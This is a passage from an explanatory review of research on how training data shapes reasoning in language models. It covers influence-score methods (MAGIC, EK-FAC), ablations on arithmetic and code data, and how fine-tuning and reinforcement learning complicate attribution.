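Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, came closer to testing the claim causally. They trained small models from scratch on equal parts web text and generated arithmetic, then tested them on 200 problems such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The training data included multiplication followed by addition, but never addition followed by multiplication. Models trained only on web text or only on code solved none of the problems. The main 152-million-parameter model solved all of them by a third of the way through training.

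The arithmetic came in four forms, in equal amounts. To find out which forms mattered, the researchers took the main model at a point where it could solve 17 of the problems and continued training it with one form left out. They ran each version three times with different random seeds.

| Text removed | What it looks like | Average number solved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | A two-step calculation in the notation of the test | 0 |
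| Isolated sums | 88 * 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 | 126 |
| Code traces | A two-step calculation as lines of code | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | A two-step calculation written out in sentences | 144 |
| Random text | A mixture of everything | 148 |

The model learned nothing without the worked examples, which demonstrate whole calculations, while removing isolated sums did limited damage. The Cohere study would predict this pattern, but removing either the verbal procedures or the code traces made little difference, although both demonstrate the same calculations. The worked examples are the only text in the test's notation, and without them the model could no longer solve even the 17 problems it had been able to solve. It may therefore have forgotten how to answer in that notation rather than how to calculate.

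Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not separate the effect of arithmetic from that of format. When they posed other problems in several formats, their models solved up to 99 percent in a familiar format and at most 2 percent in ordinary English. A cleaner test would replace the two-step worked examples with one-step examples in the same notation, which would keep the format and remove only the demonstration of how to combine steps.

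The perfect score doesn't rule out recall of individual steps either, because the new test problems combined steps that were already in the training data. There are only about 33,000 ways to multiply a whole number up to 2,999 by a number from 2 to 12, and the size of the corpus implies about 3 million distinct records of isolated sums, so almost every multiplication in the test must have appeared many times. A model that stored the result of each step could solve the problems by looking up two results in turn, as the narrow recall hypothesis proposes.

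Larger numbers provide better evidence of calculation. The main model solved 95 of 200 multiplications of four-digit numbers, though only 49 of the 200 used numbers within its training range. So it solved at least 46 of the other 151, and it had almost certainly never seen most of those products. But it solved none with five-digit numbers. The models were trained to add and subtract numbers up to 99, and none solved more than 0.5 percent of additions and subtractions with three-digit numbers. They had learned something more general than a multiplication table but much narrower than the methods children learn at school.

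### Influence scores from one run to the next

The same experiment tested influence scores against retraining. Lee and colleagues scored blocks of 512 tokens, the length of Cohere's documents. They used MAGIC, the method that predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly when Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2. But over the whole pretraining run of an 86-million-parameter model, MAGIC's internal values grew at every step until 45 percent of the scores were too large to compute. When the researchers capped the growth, the scores had rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with the retraining results, which could easily be chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

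EK-FAC estimates the effect of a small change to a finished model, so MAGIC's failure over a long run does not directly apply to it. But the researchers also tried a simpler method, which multiplies gradients at a single checkpoint without correcting for curvature. It ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, as expected, yet its scores had almost no correlation with retraining. Scores can therefore be unreliable even when the top documents look relevant, and Ruis and colleagues rely partly on the obvious relevance of theirs.

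MAGIC's rankings were accurate only for the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks after changing the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the rank correlations were between -0.01 and 0.09. The near-zero agreement between the two Cohere models may therefore reflect real differences between training runs, not just errors in the method.

The pattern across types of text was much more stable. While the model was learning the skill, worked examples and isolated sums were usually at least twice as common as expected among the most helpful 5 percent of blocks. If larger models behave similarly, Cohere's findings about kinds of documents are more trustworthy than its rankings of individual documents.

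Those two forms were about equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5 percent. Code also appears at both ends of the Cohere rankings. In the small models, removing the forms that were most common at the harmful end did the most damage, so a place at the bottom of a ranking doesn't show that a type of text is harmful overall. But with only four forms, there is a one in 24 chance that ranking them by frequency at that end and by damage from removal would give the same order.

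### Evidence from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, which makes it easier to test whether influence scores lead to better training data. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC, in an approach they call Infra, to trace reasoning ability to fine-tuning examples, which Ruis and colleagues had left out. The examples in the main Infra experiment were 17,000 problems with long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took problems that the fine-tuned model solved correctly and estimated which examples had made those solutions more probable.

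Difficult mathematics problems had more influence than easy ones on both mathematical and coding ability. Among the coding examples, easy ones had the most influence on coding. The researchers then replaced easy mathematics with hard mathematics and hard code with easy code, and fine-tuned again. They also tried the opposite change. These are the percentages that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on two larger tests:

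| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |

The recommended mixture scored best on every test, but its doubled AIME score is weaker evidence than it appears. Each AIME year has 30 problems, and the model went from three correct answers to six in one year and from two to five in the other. The opposite change also beat the original data in both years, although the paper describes it as giving the worst performance. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the opposite mixture equalled the recommended one on AIME 2025. The coding results fit the prediction better, since the model trained on the recommended mixture solved about 21 more of LiveCodeBench's 400 problems than the one trained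 on the opposite mixture.

Kou and colleagues had more success with passages that explore another approach after reaching the correct answer, a habit some researchers consider wasteful. Influence scores indicated that these passages were helpful. When the researchers cut them from the fine-tuning data and trained again, the score on MATH500 fell from 77.2 to 73.8 percent. They did not cut an equal amount of other text for comparison, so some of the drop may be due to the examples being shorter.

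They also scored individual words. In influential mathematical solutions, the highest scores often went to connecting words, such as "Wait" and "However", and to openings such as "Okay, so I". In code, headings and syntax scored highest. Words like "Wait" could mark a useful change of direction, but the results also fit the concern that influence scores depend heavily on the form of a text.

The influential JavaScript function for slopes in the Cohere study defines the calculation without working through an example. Fine-tuning can also help show whether a model can learn to carry out a calculation from code like this. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), which Ruis co-authored, tested this with short, randomly generated Python functions.

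The researchers first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 functions, giving both the code and examples of the code applied to particular inputs. Then they trained it on the code for 100 other functions, without examples. Given only the name of one of these other functions and an input, the model produced the right output 37 percent of the time. Neither stage achieved much alone. The model did better when it could see the code while answering.

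The Cohere models could therefore have learned something from a slope function in the corpus, but probably only because they had learned from other text how code relates to its results. The new paper's introduction also describes the Cohere finding more cautiously than the Cohere paper's title did. It refers to skills "correlated with" general definitions in the pretraining data, and states that existing work had not isolated whether an instruction in training is enough to produce the behaviour.

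Another experiment supports the value of general procedures. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When most of the demonstrations used a few common shifts, the model did worse on other shifts. Training on code that implements the ciphers made its performance more even across shifts, and combining code with demonstrations worked best. A developer who can't cover every case with examples might therefore do well to include the rule too. Ruis and colleagues recommend something similar for pretraining.

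### Adding code or abstract sequences to pretraining

Other researchers at Cohere tested the effect of code in pretraining by training models with and without it. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their best version trained on equal parts code and text, then mostly on text. It scored 8.2 percent higher on natural-language reasoning and 4.2 percent higher on world knowledge than a model trained on text alone. These gains are relative, so an 8.2 percent gain would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

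This is direct evidence that code can improve a model, which influence rankings alone could not provide. But the reasoning tests used tasks such as answering questions, completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to, which are very different from calculating a slope. The gain in world knowledge is also hard to explain if code mainly supplies procedures. Aryabumi and colleagues removed StackExchange as well as GitHub from their ordinary text, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of StackExchange, the source that stands out most in the Cohere rankings.

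One result in *MathaMAGICal* connects code more directly with arithmetic. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Early exposure to code apparently made arithmetic easier to learn. But removing the code traces that demonstrated the calculations from the arithmetic stage did no more damage than removing random text.

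Code may help because different programs share structure. According to *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), models in a controlled synthetic setting developed reusable components when their training sources shared a mechanism. Fine-tuning a model on invented algorithms in Python also improved its performance in other programming languages. This learning is more general than what Ruis and colleagues found, since they saw no sign of transfer between slopes and equations.

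Another line of research uses "procedural" in a different sense. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) defines procedural data as the output of simple algorithms, such as sequences of balanced brackets, sorted lists, and patterns in which each row of zeros and ones determines the next. This data contains no explanations or worked mathematics, so it isn't procedural knowledge as Ruis and colleagues define it.

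The researchers trained small models on these sequences before training them on other tasks. In one task, the model reads 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one of them. Training first on balanced brackets, which require a model to remember which bracket is still open, raised accuracy from 10 to 98 percent. Other kinds of sequence helped with other skills, including addition. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the sequences, so the order of the symbols mattered, not just their frequency.

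They also briefly trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on procedural data before ordinary pretraining. The models then needed only 55 percent as much natural-language text, 67 percent as much code and 86 percent as much mathematics to reach the same loss. A model can evidently learn useful ways of processing text from material that contains no relevant facts. But the saving was smallest for mathematics, and the result is not evidence that the Cohere models learned to calculate slopes from pages about slopes.

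The work on procedural data is more relevant to a weakness in Cohere's method, whose scores largely leave out attention. In an earlier paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) transferred only parts of a trained model to a new one. The benefit most often came from the attention layers, although for one form of addition the feed-forward layers mattered more. This adds to the concern that the Cohere scores miss documents that helped with arithmetic.

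### From past influence to future data

Suppose the Cohere rankings are accurate and worked slope calculations were among the documents that most helped the 7B model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that such a result wouldn't by itself justify adding more of those documents to the next corpus. Text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, and text that has done nothing so far may become useful after the model learns something else. Another thousand slope calculations might do little for a model that already solves most slope problems, but they could help one that has only just learned to subtract.

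The two questions also concern different changes to the data. An influence score estimates the effect of a single document, but a developer designing a corpus replaces large amounts of one kind of text with another. The effects of single documents may not add up to the effect of the whole replacement.

Matlin and colleagues illustrate the gap with an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find text that made a small model produce toxic language. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The method fell short partly because common function words and stray tokens in harmless documents also scored high. Once the researchers separated these from toxic passages and discouraged the model from learning those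 passages, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

Notation and layout may have a similar effect on the Cohere scores. The study's finding is still a reasonable source of hypotheses about useful text. To turn it into advice, a developer would have to select documents that demonstrate procedures from a new corpus, train on them, and compare the result with a way of choosing data that takes less compute. Matlin and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for influence methods in general, and would count the compute used to calculate the scores against those methods. They report no new experiments, so it is still unknown whether influence methods would perform better.

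### Models that learn from their own attempts

The Cohere study used 2024 models and exercises with small numbers. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Developers train such systems partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes successful approaches more likely.

We can conclude without any influence scores that a new proof can't be a stored answer, because no earlier document contains it. But a model could still build the proof from remembered theorems and techniques, and we can't determine from the Cohere study how much it recalls and how much it works out. The study's two models did not have to choose an approach, notice that it had failed or try another. Kou and colleagues found that text showing some of these habits matters for harder mathematics.

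Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own attempts, which no pretraining corpus contains. A study that scored only pretraining documents would credit them with behaviour that the model may have learned from those attempts. It would also have to assume that the effects of pretraining last through the later training. That assumption is already uncertain for the fine-tuning in the Cohere study, and it is harder to defend for long reinforcement learning.

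Pretraining documents could still matter a lot. In another version of their experiment, Cook and colleagues first trained models on the code for all the functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that involved only some of them. The models also got better at running functions whose code they had seen in training but never practised. Ordinary fine-tuning on solutions produced this effect more slowly, because the models began by memorising the examples. On LeetCode programming problems, which resemble text the models had seen in pretraining, training on the code first gave no clear advantage over practice alone.

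If the same thing happens at a larger scale, a document that describes a procedure might have little effect on a model until reinforcement learning teaches the model to use that procedure. Influence scores calculated before that stage would rank the document too low.
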